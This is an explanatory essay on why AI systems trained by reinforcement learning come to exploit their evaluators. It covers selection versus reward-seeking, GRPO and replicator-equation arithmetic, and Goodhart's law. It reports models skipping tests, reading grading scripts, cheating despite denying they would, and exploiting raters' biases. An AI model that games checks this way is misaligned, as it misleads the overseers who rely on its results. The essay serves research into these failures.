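# Selection without representation as an explanation of evaluator exploitation

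## What the explanation claims and what it denies

Selection without representation is an explanation of a common fault in trained AI systems: they produce outputs that pass a check without doing what the check's designers wanted it to verify. According to this explanation, training makes high-scoring outputs more common whatever the reason for the score. Outputs with this fault can therefore become more common even if nothing inside the system carries information about who or what assigns the scores. The *evaluator* is whoever or whatever assigns the scores, whether a person, a test suite or another AI model. The *check* is the criterion the evaluator actually applies, which may differ from the one the designers intended. An *exploit* is an output or course of action that passes the check without fulfilling its purpose.

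*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a post by researchers at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, uses the example of a coding model that marks difficult tests as skipped to illustrate a narrow learned rule that involves no reasoning about reward. Programmers check their code with short programs called unit tests, and pytest, a common tool for running them in Python, has a marker that makes it skip a test. A skipped test does not count as a failure, so if the check only requires that no test fails, a model that marks every difficult test will pass with the bugs still in the code.

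On one account of the behaviour, training made submissions with the marker more likely because they scored well, and the model now adds the marker out of habit. On the other account, the model has information about what the grader looks at and adds the marker because of that information. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a system of this second kind. It might go to great lengths to make the tests pass while it believes its reward depends on them, but it would put its effort elsewhere if it came to believe that they no longer counted.

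Counting exploits does not decide between the two accounts, because both are compatible with a high rate or a low one. *CheatBench* (2026) compared nine AI agents and found that Grok 4.7 cheated most, at an overall rate of 77.9%, and Claude Opus 5.5 least, at 11.2%. Knowing when models cheat is also of limited help. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models on twenty tasks, three times each, and more of the models tended to attempt cheating on the harder tasks. A habit triggered by difficulty would produce that pattern, and so would a policy of cheating whenever honest work looks likely to fail. Models' answers about whether they would cheat are not reliable evidence either. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas and then cheated in 86% of 120 episodes built on impossible coding tasks.

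### Policies, rewards and reward models

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Drawing one piece after another produces a whole answer or a series of actions on a computer. The model can therefore be treated as a *policy*, a rule that gives each input a probability distribution over outputs. Its weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers, determine the policy. Developers first set the weights through pretraining, in which the model is trained to predict existing text. By the time later stages begin, the model has therefore already absorbed a good deal of material about software tests, exam markers and the training of AI systems.

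One of those later stages is reinforcement learning. The system produces outputs, an evaluator gives each a number, called the *reward*, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded outputs more probable. For code, the evaluator is often a program that runs tests. No such program exists for advice or essays, so developers use human feedback, in which people rate answers or say which of two they prefer. People are slow and expensive, so developers commonly train a second model, the *learned reward model*, to predict the ratings and score outputs in their place.

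In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) divides the process into four steps. Something collects information about the system's behaviour, a person, model or program evaluates that information, a computer stores the resulting number, and training then updates the weights. The evaluator therefore judges only the information it receives, which may leave out some of what happened.

Gaining high reward through exploits is *reward hacking*. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance by the true reward. That definition does not refer to what the system knows. *Reward-seeking* means choosing actions according to what one believes the evaluator rewards. Højmark and colleagues point out that neither implies the other. The skipping habit is reward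 hacking without reward-seeking, while a reward-seeker that believes its grader rewards good conduct may behave impeccably.

### What counts as representing the evaluator

A language model can have information about graders that doesn't affect what it does. For example, it may correctly explain how a test suite works and then write the same code it would have written without that knowledge. A *representation of the evaluator* therefore has to be defined as an internal state that carries information about what the evaluator accepts and that the system uses to choose its output.

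An experimenter can test whether a system uses its information about the evaluator by changing only that information and checking whether the output changes. Let π(y | x, e) be the probability that the policy produces output y on task x when its information about the evaluator is e. If replacing e with some other e′ leaves these probabilities unchanged, the system is not using that information. If they shift towards outputs that would score well under e′, it is. A shift in some unrelated direction might only mean that the new information was distracting.

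Changing *only* the information about the evaluator is hard in practice. A model that learns its grader likes a certain coding style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. Højmark and colleagues dealt with this by training models on invented documents in which the grader's preferences conflict with someone else's. Reading a model's written reasoning can't replace this kind of test because, as they note, a model can reason about oversight and then ignore what the overseer prefers, or act on a belief about its grader without writing it down.

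The skipping model could stand at any of three grades.

A model with a fixed habit marks difficult tests as skipped wherever they appear. It does so even when told that the grader now counts skipped tests as failures. The habit responds to difficulty, which is a property of the task, not of the grader.

A cue is a feature of the input that happens to go with a particular evaluator or payoff. Suppose that in training, every automatically graded task came with a folder called "tests", and tasks with a human reviewer never did. The model might learn to skip tests only when the folder is present. As long as the pairing held, it would in effect tell the two evaluators apart, but it would still skip tests if a task with the folder had a human reviewer.

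If a system has a belief about the evaluator that guides its choices, information about the evaluator can change its output however it arrives, such as in a prompt, a grading script or a pretraining document, even if training never paired that information with a reward. The system also combines it with other information. For example, on learning that the reviewer opens only the first file, it might put the skipped tests in the second.

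A cue response barely meets the definition, since a state that detects the folder carries information about the evaluator, much as smoke carries information about fire. The disagreement is over beliefs. A large enough set of cue responses could look like a belief until someone tested the model with information outside that set, and Højmark and colleagues say of their own dividing line, "The boundary is not sharp." They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified range of inputs, so the same model might act from habit in ordinary chat and from beliefs about graders in coding tasks.

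None of the grades establishes whether a system intends to deceive anyone or whether it is conscious. A chess program chooses moves by working out its opponent's replies, and few people take that as evidence of consciousness. On intention, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) contrasts attributing intentions wherever doing so helps to predict behaviour with looking for distinct internal states that correspond to them. It concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Even if that conclusion is too strong, an intervention establishes what an output depends on, and calling that dependence "intent" takes a further argument. The intervention also doesn't identify the system's motive, because it gives the same result whether the system values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other aim.

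### How an exploit arose and what produces it now

People often confuse how an exploit was acquired (how a previously improbable output became probable) with how it operates now (what the output depends on).

*Steering RL Training* trained a small model on coding problems with a loophole that let the model define the test function to its own benefit. The original model almost never exploited the loophole, and neither did a baseline that went through reinforcement learning. Once training exposed the loophole, the model exploited it in a variety of ways that surprised the experimenters. The comparison is good evidence that training produced the exploit and that the model was not just confused by its instructions. It doesn't show whether the trained model now writes these test functions from habit, in response to some feature of the prompt, or because it has information about what the evaluator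 will run.

The terminology adds to the confusion. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* observes that, in one common sense, the term describes a relation between a model, the reward that trained it and the reward its developers really wanted, so nobody can diagnose reward hacking without reference to a training process. Reward hacking in this sense is partly about the model's history, while reward-seeking is about how the model works now.

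The answers to the two questions can differ in either direction. If a model that reads the grading script scores better than one that doesn't, training will strengthen that behavior, and a process that involves no insight will have produced a system that uses information about its evaluator. Conversely, an exploit might begin with explicit reasoning about a grader and, after many rewarded repetitions, continue without it.

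"Selection without representation" combines a claim about how a system acquired an exploit, through selection, with a claim about how the exploit now works, without a representation of the evaluator. Evidence for one claim is not automatically evidence for the other. The modest form of the explanation denies only that "this system has information about the evaluator" can be inferred from "this output fools the evaluator". The stronger form claims that particular exploits do not use such information, which requires evidence for each exploit.

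### The argument from how training works

Sam Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) starts from an argument that Ringer once took at face value: humans reward actions they approve of and can be fooled into approving, models will take advantage of this to get more reward, and so models will become deceptive. Ringer objects to the idea that a model acts *to get* reward. In standard reinforcement learning, the system acts, a separate function scores the actions, and gradient descent changes the weights, but the system never receives the score. Ringer suggests that if there were someone inside, they would experience waking without memories, acting, blacking out and waking again slightly changed.

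The usual comparison of reinforcement learning to a dog that learns to sit for biscuits is therefore misleading. Ringer instead describes a breeder who asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the others. Eventually there is a dog that sits on command, though no dog has ever had a biscuit. Ringer therefore advises seeing reinforcement learning through "the lens of selection, not the lens of incentivisation". The breeding comparison is also imperfect, since gradient descent changes one network by small steps rather than choosing among a hundred finished ones, but it avoids implying that the model receives a reward.

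Ringer's example is CoinRun, a video game in which Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran right. On Ringer's view this needs little explanation, because the reward had selected equally for "move towards the coin" and "always move right". Someone who thinks in terms of incentives has to say that the agent wanted the coin and then, oddly, wanted something else.

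Ringer then divides the original argument into two claims. The first is that evaluators may reward behaviour they would reject if they knew more, in which case training strengthens that behaviour. This explanation does not require the system to know anything. The second is that training may build a system that pursues an internal goal closely correlated with the evaluator's scores, and such a system could turn to deception. Ringer regards both as possible.

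Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) had made much of the same argument five months earlier, with more attention to what a reward strengthens. Turner wrote that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the update strengthens the computations that led to that act, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. Thoughts about the button played no part in the act, so the update doesn't strengthen a plan to seize the button.

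Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing systems that aim at reward, just as evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, the spread of an organism's genes through itself and its relatives) without producing creatures that aim at it. More precisely, if an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward equally selects for reaching red objects. Likewise, as long as skipping the tests and satisfying the grader always coincide, the reward cannot favour a system that aims at the grader over one that simply skips the tests.

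Turner limits the essay to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from scored outputs. Turner also says that starting from a pretrained language model changes the initial computations in ways the essay does not analyse, which is a large exception today. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection to the central claim from the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner's thesis concerns what a system cares about. The essay defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward, and Turner allows that such an agent might contain no explicit representation of reward. Even if Turner is right about motives, a model might still use information about its grader in pursuit of something else.

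Ringer goes too far in arguing that a learned goal will obviously not be "get more reward" because the model never sees the reward. The model does not see the number, but it may have read a great deal about graders in pretraining, and a coding agent can sometimes open the grading script itself. Højmark and colleagues report that some training versions of OpenAI's o3 model frequently did so. Reinforcement learning can lead a system to exploit an evaluator without information about it, but this does not mean that the system lacks that information.

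### The rival view: playing the training game

Ringer and Turner were answering the view that a model must know what evaluators can verify in order to mislead them, at least reliably and across many tasks. Ajeya Cotra gave the fullest early statement of this view in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022). Cotra imagines a company that uses human feedback to train a very capable model, "Alex", on a wide range of tasks. Alex learns in detail about its own training, including the psychology of its raters, because the training data are full of evidence about both and because its work requires it to understand people and machine learning.

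Cotra calls this *situational awareness* and treats it as a spectrum. Video game characters have none. A dog can understand that it is less likely to be shouted at if it steals food when nobody is watching. Alex would be more like a student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marking of essays. Raters hold false beliefs, have political biases and notice some kinds of harm more than others, so a model that knew these things would score higher by exploiting them than by being straightforwardly honest. Cotra expects training to push Alex into exploiting the raters this way, "intentionally and knowingly disregarding their intent whenever that conflicts with maximizing reward", and calls this playing the training game.

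Under Carlsmith's tighter definition, a training-gamer understands the process that trains it and aims its efforts at some part of that process. It resembles an engineer who works to get good performance reviews, rather than one who works to make good widgets and gets good reviews as a result.

Carlsmith also grants much of the opposing case. Citing Turner and Ringer, he accepts that reinforcement learning leaves open which goals, if any, a system ends up with, so the existence of reward-seekers is a substantive hypothesis. He still thinks the hypothesis deserves extra weight from the outset, because goals close to reward lead to highly rewarded behaviour, and when a goal easily diverges from reward, trainers can build situations that expose and penalise it.

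Carlsmith even gives an example of selection without gaming, borrowing from the journalist Kelsey Piper. A rater compares two answers to the question of whether an AI wants to help humans. One is a cheerful yes. The other, which may be truer, is that the AI in some sense wants many things, many of which would not help humans. The rater will probably prefer the cheerful yes, and Carlsmith notes that training would then penalise honesty even in a model that was not playing the training game.

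The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest, because Cotra and Carlsmith do not need every exploit to rest on knowledge of the evaluator, and Ringer and Turner do not rule out systems that have such knowledge. They disagree about which kind of system further training of capable models will tend to produce, and high scores alone cannot settle that. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, compare the reward-pursuing and "chiselled" pictures and observe that reinforcement learning would favour the behaviour of either kind of system.

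The difference matters once the evaluator changes. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. If a reviewer who reads every test replaces the program that counts failures, a system that skips tests out of habit will keep doing so, even though the reviewer can see it, until further training gradually removes the habit. But a system acting on beliefs about its evaluator will stop skipping tests when it learns of the reviewer, and may start exploiting whatever the reviewer cannot check.

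## How reward updates reinforce whatever passes the check

Both sides of that dispute accept that reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Most of the arithmetic behind this effect can be seen in a single training step.

### One training step

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a widely used algorithm for training language models on tasks that a program can score. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides each GRPO step into sampling, scoring, normalising and updating.

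Suppose the task is to repair a faulty program, and the check requires only that no test fails. The policy produces eight attempts, and the evaluator gives 1 to each attempt that passes and 0 to each that doesn't. If three pass, the average score is 0.375. The algorithm subtracts that average from every score, which leaves +0.625 for each pass and −0.375 for each failure. (GRPO then divides these numbers by the spread of the scores, which doesn't change their signs.) The algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the log-probability of the three passing attempts and lower that of the five failures, each in proportion to its adjusted score.

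Suppose two of the passing attempts repaired the program and the third marked the difficult test as skipped. All three receive the same +0.625.

In symbols, the update for one sampled output is

Δθ = α (r − r̄) ∇ log π(y | x)

As before, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to output y on task x. θ is the model's weights, and Δθ is the change in them. The gradient, ∇ log π(y | x), has one entry for each weight: the rate at which the log-probability of y rises as that weight increases. Moving the weights along the gradient therefore makes y more likely. The score is r, the average score is r̄, and α is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step.

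The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) splits the policy-gradient formula into two parts, a direction that makes an output more likely and a single number for how good the output was. The weights move in that direction if the number is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. The main algorithms differ in how they estimate whether an output is above average, but *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) classes GRPO and two common alternatives, PPO and RLOO, as policy-gradient methods of this kind.

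The formula comes from Williams's 1992 paper, *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, which proved that updates of this form, averaged over many samples, move the weights in a direction that raises the expected score. In Williams's set-up, an external evaluator scores the network's output with a single number, and every unit in the network receives that number.

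The evaluator contributes only the score r to the update. The gradient depends on the model and its output, so a programmer could compute it without knowing that an evaluator existed. The score might be high because the program works, because the test never ran or because a tired rater misread the answer, and the formula has no term that distinguishes these cases. Williams suggested that "non-model-based" would describe these algorithms better than "simple", since they climb towards higher scores without estimating the slope.

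Developers can base the reward on more information by adding up several criteria, or by scoring each step of a solution as well as the final answer. This changes which outputs score well, but the update still receives only scores. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checks, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe a policy trained against a model that scored individual reasoning steps. When experimenters rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared, so a good part of the gain had come from wording. The loss of information is more obvious when the check covers only the final answer, because such an objective doesn't distinguish an answer that the model derived from one that it found by guessing and checking (*Right Answer, Wrong Method*, 2026).

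### The replicator equation

The effect of many updates is easier to follow in the probabilities than in the weights. If the possible answers to a task are sorted into kinds, the share pᵢ is the probability that the policy produces an answer of kind i, and rᵢ is the average score of such answers. With a pass-or-fail check, rᵢ is the pass rate for that kind. The average score r̄ is the sum of pᵢrᵢ over all the kinds.

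Now idealise the training step. Suppose that training raises the log-probability of each kind in exact proportion to its score above average, in steps so small that time can be treated as continuous:

d(log pᵢ)/dt = rᵢ − r̄

The rate of change of log pᵢ equals the rate of change of pᵢ divided by pᵢ. Multiplying both sides by pᵢ gives

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

This is the replicator equation. A kind of answer gains share if it scores above the current average and loses share if it scores below. The changes add up to zero, so the shares still sum to one. The learning rate doesn't appear because it has been absorbed into the unit of time.

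The equation comes from evolutionary game theory, where it describes a population of competing types. If each individual of type i leaves offspring at rate rᵢ, the number of such individuals grows at rate rᵢ while the whole population grows at the average rate r̄, so the type's share grows at rate rᵢ − r̄. Biologists call rᵢ the type's fitness. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the term "population-policy equivalence" for the correspondence between such a population and a policy. For example, a policy that gives an answer a probability of 0.3 behaves like a population in which 30% of the individuals are of that type.

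Rad and colleagues derive equations of this family for GRPO and compare the algorithm to natural selection. Their comparison also covers random departures from the average case. Because each step uses only a handful of samples, the shares drift randomly, much like genetic drift in small populations, and this drift shrinks as the number of samples grows. Neither GRPO nor natural selection introduces new types. The replicator equation contains no mutation, so a type whose share is exactly zero stays at zero.

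*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compared the replicator equation with ordinary policy-gradient training of a softmax policy, the usual kind, in which the softmax function turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. Ordinary training has an extra factor equal to the output's own probability, so rare outputs grow more slowly than the replicator equation predicts. According to Rad and colleagues, this factor disappears and the replicator form returns if the trainer also penalises each update for moving far from the current policy.

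The extra factor affects how quickly the mixture changes more than where it ends up. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses a mixture of fixed policies whose shares change by ordinary gradient ascent, and proves that the share of every policy scoring below the maximum eventually shrinks to zero.

### Three kinds of answer

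In a hypothetical example, a model answers questions of one type. At the start, 30% of its answers are correct, 60% are plainly wrong and 10% are wrong but convincing. The check passes 80% of the correct answers, 20% of the plainly wrong ones and 95% of the convincing errors. If these pass rates stay fixed, the replicator equation has an exact solution in which each type's share is proportional to its starting share multiplied by e^(rᵢt), where rᵢ is that type's pass rate and t is time.

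| Time | Correct (accuracy) | Plainly wrong | Wrong but convincing | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Accuracy rises at first because the average pass rate starts at only 0.46. Correct answers and convincing errors both pass much more often than that, so they become more common and plainly wrong answers become rarer. This raises the average pass rate, which reaches 0.80, the pass rate of correct answers, at about time 4.2. Accuracy peaks at that point, at 0.56. Afterward, correct answers pass less often than average and become less common, although their own pass rate stays the same. By about time 13, the model is less accurate than when training began.

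Convincing errors become more common relative to correct answers from the first step. Their ratio to correct answers starts at one to three and grows by a factor of e^(0.15t), where 0.15 is the gap between the two pass rates, so the two are equally common at about time 7.3. Early on, the decline of the plainly wrong answers hides this shift. A developer who watched only the pass rate would see steady improvement throughout, because under the replicator equation the average score rises at a rate equal to the variance of the scores among the kinds, which is never negative.

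None of the three kinds of answer contains any information about the evaluator. The calculation uses only starting shares and pass rates, and a pass rate describes how the check treats an answer; the model does not use it. The table would be the same whether convincing errors passed because of a confident tone or because they cited sources that the rater had no time to look up. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* recommends testing arguments about training by restating them without the word "reward", and this argument still holds when restated that way.

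An outsider could still learn something about the evaluator from the trained model. If 87% of the model's answers are convincing errors, the check probably tends to pass them. But telling the model in this example that its evaluator had changed would not change any of its answer probabilities, so the model has no representation of the evaluator in the sense defined earlier.

Real training runs can follow the same curve. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model using an evaluator model's replies to questions about its solutions, rather than correct answers, as the reward signal. Accuracy improved strongly at first, then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. Late answers often included empty assurances that the conclusion was the only logical one and repeated the final answer endlessly.

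*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar split between training score and accuracy in an agent whose reward added up several terms, of which correctness was only one and the hardest to earn. Average accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9% while the training score stood at about 0.50. The report says this happened because the model learned it could collect points without the work of being correct. A model that had worked out the scoring formula could produce these results, but so could one that hadn't, because reward updates would have reinforced busy, well-formatted answers if they scored above average.

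### When convincing errors pass less often

If the check passes 70% of convincing errors instead of 95%, the outcome reverses. Accuracy is 0.77 at time 5, 0.89 at time 10 and 0.96 at time 20, and it approaches 1. Convincing errors still grow at first, from 10% of answers to about 16% near time 3.8, because their pass rate is well above the early average. They decline once correct answers have raised the average pass rate above 70%. A developer who stopped training at the peak would have a model that was far more accurate than the original but also produced convincing errors more often.

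With equal pass rates of 80%, the two kinds keep their starting ratio of three to one and accuracy levels off at 0.75.

The outcome depends on whether some kind of wrong answer passes more often than correct answers do. A strict check can still allow this, because rejecting many correct answers lowers the pass rate that an exploit has to exceed. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics on average, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. On the science questions, a wrong answer that passed two times in three would pass more often than the correct ones.

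### What the derivation assumes

Training can reinforce an exploit only if the model already produces it sometimes. If the share of convincing errors started at zero, it would stay at zero, and accuracy in the example would climb towards 1. Rad and colleagues make the same point about correct answers, that training has nothing to amplify if the model never samples one. A language model rarely gives any output a probability of exactly zero, but an output that never appears in the samples earns no reward.

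The check must also consistently pass the same kind of wrong answer. At the start of the example, 31% of all wrong answers pass. Suppose every wrong answer had the same 31% chance of passing. No kind of wrong answer would then beat the correct answers, and accuracy would reach 0.83 at time 5 and 0.98 at time 10. In the original example, the model ends up almost always wrong, despite the same initial error rate.

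Rad and colleagues generalise this result. When errors are random, the direction of learning depends on the rate at which correct answers pass minus the rate at which wrong answers pass. If the difference is positive, errors slow training down but don't change where it ends. If it is negative, training makes the model worse. In their experiments on Python programming, the direction of learning reversed at zero, as predicted.

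Actual models do not always behave as this theory predicts. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after the rewards were reversed on 40% of questions, against 75.9% with clean rewards. In the same study, a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although the theory predicts slower learning at worst. Gupta and Joshi also found that random errors lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

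Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested consistent errors directly. They trained two small language models, which started at about 20% accuracy, to add and subtract decimals, and planted known faults in the checker. Moderate random errors only delayed learning. In other runs, the checker passed any answer that contained a chosen word, right or wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, accuracy reached 85.6% with a clean checker, but stalled at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python". The models did not exploit a fault that occurred only half the time, which fits the case of convincing errors that pass less often than correct answers.

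The outcome in these experiments depended on how common the rewarded pattern was at the start and how good the answers containing it were by the true standard. Common patterns led to collapse when those answers were poor and to a plateau when they were good. The plateau occurred because once nearly every answer passed, training had no differences left to act on. Egashira and colleagues also found that a narrower fault could do more damage than a wider one. When the checker accepted wrong answers close to the true value on either side, accuracy reached a plateau. When it accepted them on only one side, fewer wrong answers passed at the start, but the final result was worse.

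Finally, training must run long enough. A developer who stopped the example at time 4 would see nearly the best accuracy it ever reaches. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* notes that stopping early, based on separately measured accuracy, can avoid the collapse but does not fix the evaluator's weakness.

As a safeguard, developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, measured by the KL divergence, which has much the same effect as stopping early. If the penalty has weight β, the best achievable policy gives each kind of answer a share proportional to its starting share times e^(rᵢ/β), which is the replicator solution at time 1/β. With a weight of 0.1, the example would therefore settle at the row for time 10, with an accuracy of 0.40 and a pass rate of 0.89. A weight of about 0.24 would hold it near peak accuracy, but choosing that value requires a measure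 of accuracy that doesn't rely on the faulty check.

### What an update strengthens

The example treats kinds of answer as separate items whose shares rise and fall independently, but in a neural network, an update changes weights that help produce many different outputs. The update therefore strengthens the computations behind an output, as Turner argued, and these can include parts that did not contribute to the score.

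When Egashira and colleagues rewarded the word "python", the model learned to write code-like text and then state an arbitrary number as the code's output, although it could have kept its correct working and added the word. The checker rewarded a word, but training reinforced the way of answering in which that word usually appeared. When the rewarded word was "Certainly", that way of answering was harmless, and the model mostly went on doing correct arithmetic after an agreeable opening.

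In a cleaner demonstration, Barzdukas and colleagues trained a small language model to answer half the time as "Alice" and half as "Bob". Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. The questions under the two labels were identical. They then applied reinforcement learning to A questions alone, rewarding correct answers whatever the name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on A questions and fell from 0.40 to zero on B questions, although training had never penalised answers to B questions. The reward had selected Alice's whole policy, including her refusals. Because the model was designed to mix two policies, the result shows that such selection can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

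The same argument applies to exploits. A model may skip the difficult test out of habit or after reading the grading script, but it submits the same code and earns the same score either way. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, however, that reasoning is part of the output y, and the update raises the probability of both the reasoning and the code.

How often successful exploits involve reasoning about the evaluator is an empirical question. In one coding environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found visible reward hacking only once direct probing also showed measurable signs that the model had internalised the evaluator's criterion. This doesn't establish that the exploits depended on that knowledge. But when a prediction about the evaluator helps produce a passing answer, the update strengthens the prediction too, by the same formula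 that strengthens a habit involving no such prediction.

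## Goodhart's law: why selecting on an imperfect measure favours its errors

In the three-answer example, accuracy fell because the check passed convincing errors more often than correct answers, but those pass rates were assumptions. Goodhart's law gives a more general reason to expect something like them. When someone selects hard on an imperfect measure, the measure tends to overrate the winners.

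The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ..." (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 overview of problems in the theory of agents). Marilyn Strathern later put the idea in a better-known form: once people make a measure their target, it stops being a good measure.

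For a trained system, the measure is the evaluator's score. The *true value* of an output is how well it does what the designers wanted, and the *error* is the score minus the true value. An exploit scores well and has little true value, so its error is large and positive. Errors affect selection only if they change the ranking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if an evaluator added the same bonus to every output, every score would be wrong but the same output would win.

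### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. They use the word "regulator" for whoever relies on the measure.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. Choosing the highest-scoring outputs favours lucky outputs as well as good ones. A basketball team that drafted players on height alone would get some who played badly. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this type unavoidable, because every inexact measure has some noise.

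*Extremal* failure happens when selection reaches cases unlike those in which people established the link between measure and goal. The regulator may have fitted a simple rule that holds only for ordinary cases, or the link itself may change at the extremes. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for. Similarly, if longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

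*Causal* failure happens when the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Someone who uses wind measurements to decide where to build windmills may build so many that they slow the wind. If a language model's informative answers tend to be long, a trainer who increases length directly will get longer answers that are no more informative.

*Adversarial* failure requires another party with goals of its own. In a well-known but possibly untrue story, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. The breeders had to know what the authorities were paying for. In Manheim and Garrabrant's formal version, the other party acts after seeing which measure the regulator has chosen.

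The regressional, extremal and causal mechanisms arise from noise, extrapolation and careless intervention, and none of them requires the thing being measured to know about the measure. Selection without representation therefore rests on these three mechanisms, while a system that plays the training game would be a case of the adversarial one, which does require that knowledge.

The categories overlap. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* observes that the adversarial type is defined in terms of agents, while the regressional and extremal types are defined statistically. An adversary can also use the other mechanisms, for instance by steering the regulator towards extreme cases where the measure fails. A reward model's failure on unusual outputs therefore doesn't show whether anything was aiming at that failure.

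The same commentary questions whether regressional failure belongs under Goodhart's law, since Goodhart was describing a regularity that collapses. The objection has some force, because in the simplest regressional case the link between score and value survives, although the scores become misleading.

### Half of a high score is error

Suppose an output's score S is the sum of its true value V and an error E, where V and E are independent and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average error over all outputs is then zero, so the evaluator is unbiased.

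Among outputs that score exactly 4, the expected values of V and E must add up to 4. They must also be equal, because V and E have the same distribution and contribute to S in the same way. The expected true value and the expected error are therefore both 2, so an evaluator with no bias across all outputs overrates this group by two points on average.

If the variances differ, the expected true value of an output with score s is

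E[V | S = s] = s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

On average, each source of variation contributes to a high score in proportion to its variance. If the error had a third of the true value's variance, an output scoring 4 would have an expected true value of 3. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give a version of this rule in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and interpret it as a split of optimisation effort between improving the output and selecting noise.

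An evaluator who knows the variances can correct for the bias. If the variances are equal, the correction is to halve every score. This removes the bias from the estimate of the winner's value, but only a better measure would change which output wins.

Regressional failure alone is fairly mild. An output that scores 6 still has a higher expected true value than one that scores 4 (3 instead of 2). Gao and colleagues point out that if this were the only problem, true value would never fall as the score rose. It can fall only if the errors have a different distribution or depend on the output's true value.

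### Heavy-tailed errors

When the true value and the error are both normally distributed, very large values of either are extremely rare, so a high score most likely combines a moderately high true value with a moderately high error. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, so extreme values are far more common. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, a very high score most likely comes from an ordinary output with a huge error.

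A hypothetical evaluator with a single rare flaw has a similar effect. Suppose true values follow the same normal distribution as before and the evaluator scores them perfectly, except that one output in 10,000, regardless of quality, contains something that adds 10 points. Among outputs scoring at least 3, the average true value is about 3.1. Among those scoring at least 4 it is 1.0, and among those scoring at least 5 it is 0.01, practically the average for unselected outputs. Outputs that deserve a 5 occur about once in 3.5 million, so the flawed scores swamp them. (This error cannot exceed 10 and so is not heavy-tailed in the strict sense. A threshold of 12 would make selection useful again.)

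Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, when the error is independent of true value, the outcome depends on the tails of their distributions. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value, the expected true value of the selected outputs falls back to the unselected average as the required score rises. If the error's tail is light enough, expected true value grows without limit, provided that true value has no ceiling. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

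Heavy tails also undermine the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Kwa and colleagues show that a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward by copying the starting model almost all the time and, on rare occasions, producing an output with an enormous error. Its KL divergence from the starting model can be arbitrarily close to zero, and it is no more useful than that model. They prove that such policies exist, but note that training might not find them.

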